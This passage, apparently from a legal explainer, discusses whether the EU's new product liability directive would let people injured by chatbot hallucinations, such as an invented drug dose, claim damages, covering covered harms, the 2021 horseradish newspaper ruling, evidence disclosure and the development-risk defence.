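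Article 15 of the directive forbids contract terms that exclude or limit this liability towards an injured person, so a cap of 100 dollars like those in some chatbot contracts would have no effect on such a claim. Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety that the public is entitled to expect. They must consider how the company presented the product, but according to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

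However, the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Moffatt's overpaid fare would not qualify, because it is a purely financial loss, and neither would damage to Walters' or the publishers' reputations. A patient injured by taking a dangerous dose that a chatbot invented would have suffered a kind of harm the directive covers.

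Even that patient might not win, because the preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case under the old directive about a newspaper column on herbal remedies. The column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the false advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could compare a chatbot's answer with that column. The patient could reply that the software is defective because it generated a dose when it should have abstained. The patient's argument seems better, since a newspaper does not generate its advice for each reader, but no court has yet had the chance to rule on it under the new directive.

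The patient would also have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which could include the logs that the sofa shop's customer could not see. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. A provider that has printed "AI can make mistakes" under every answer for years will have trouble arguing that nobody could have known about hallucinations. It could still argue that they are not a defect, because the public doesn't expect a chatbot to be right every time. A court would then have to decide what level of accuracy the public is entitled to expect,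 for example when a chatbot gives drug doses.
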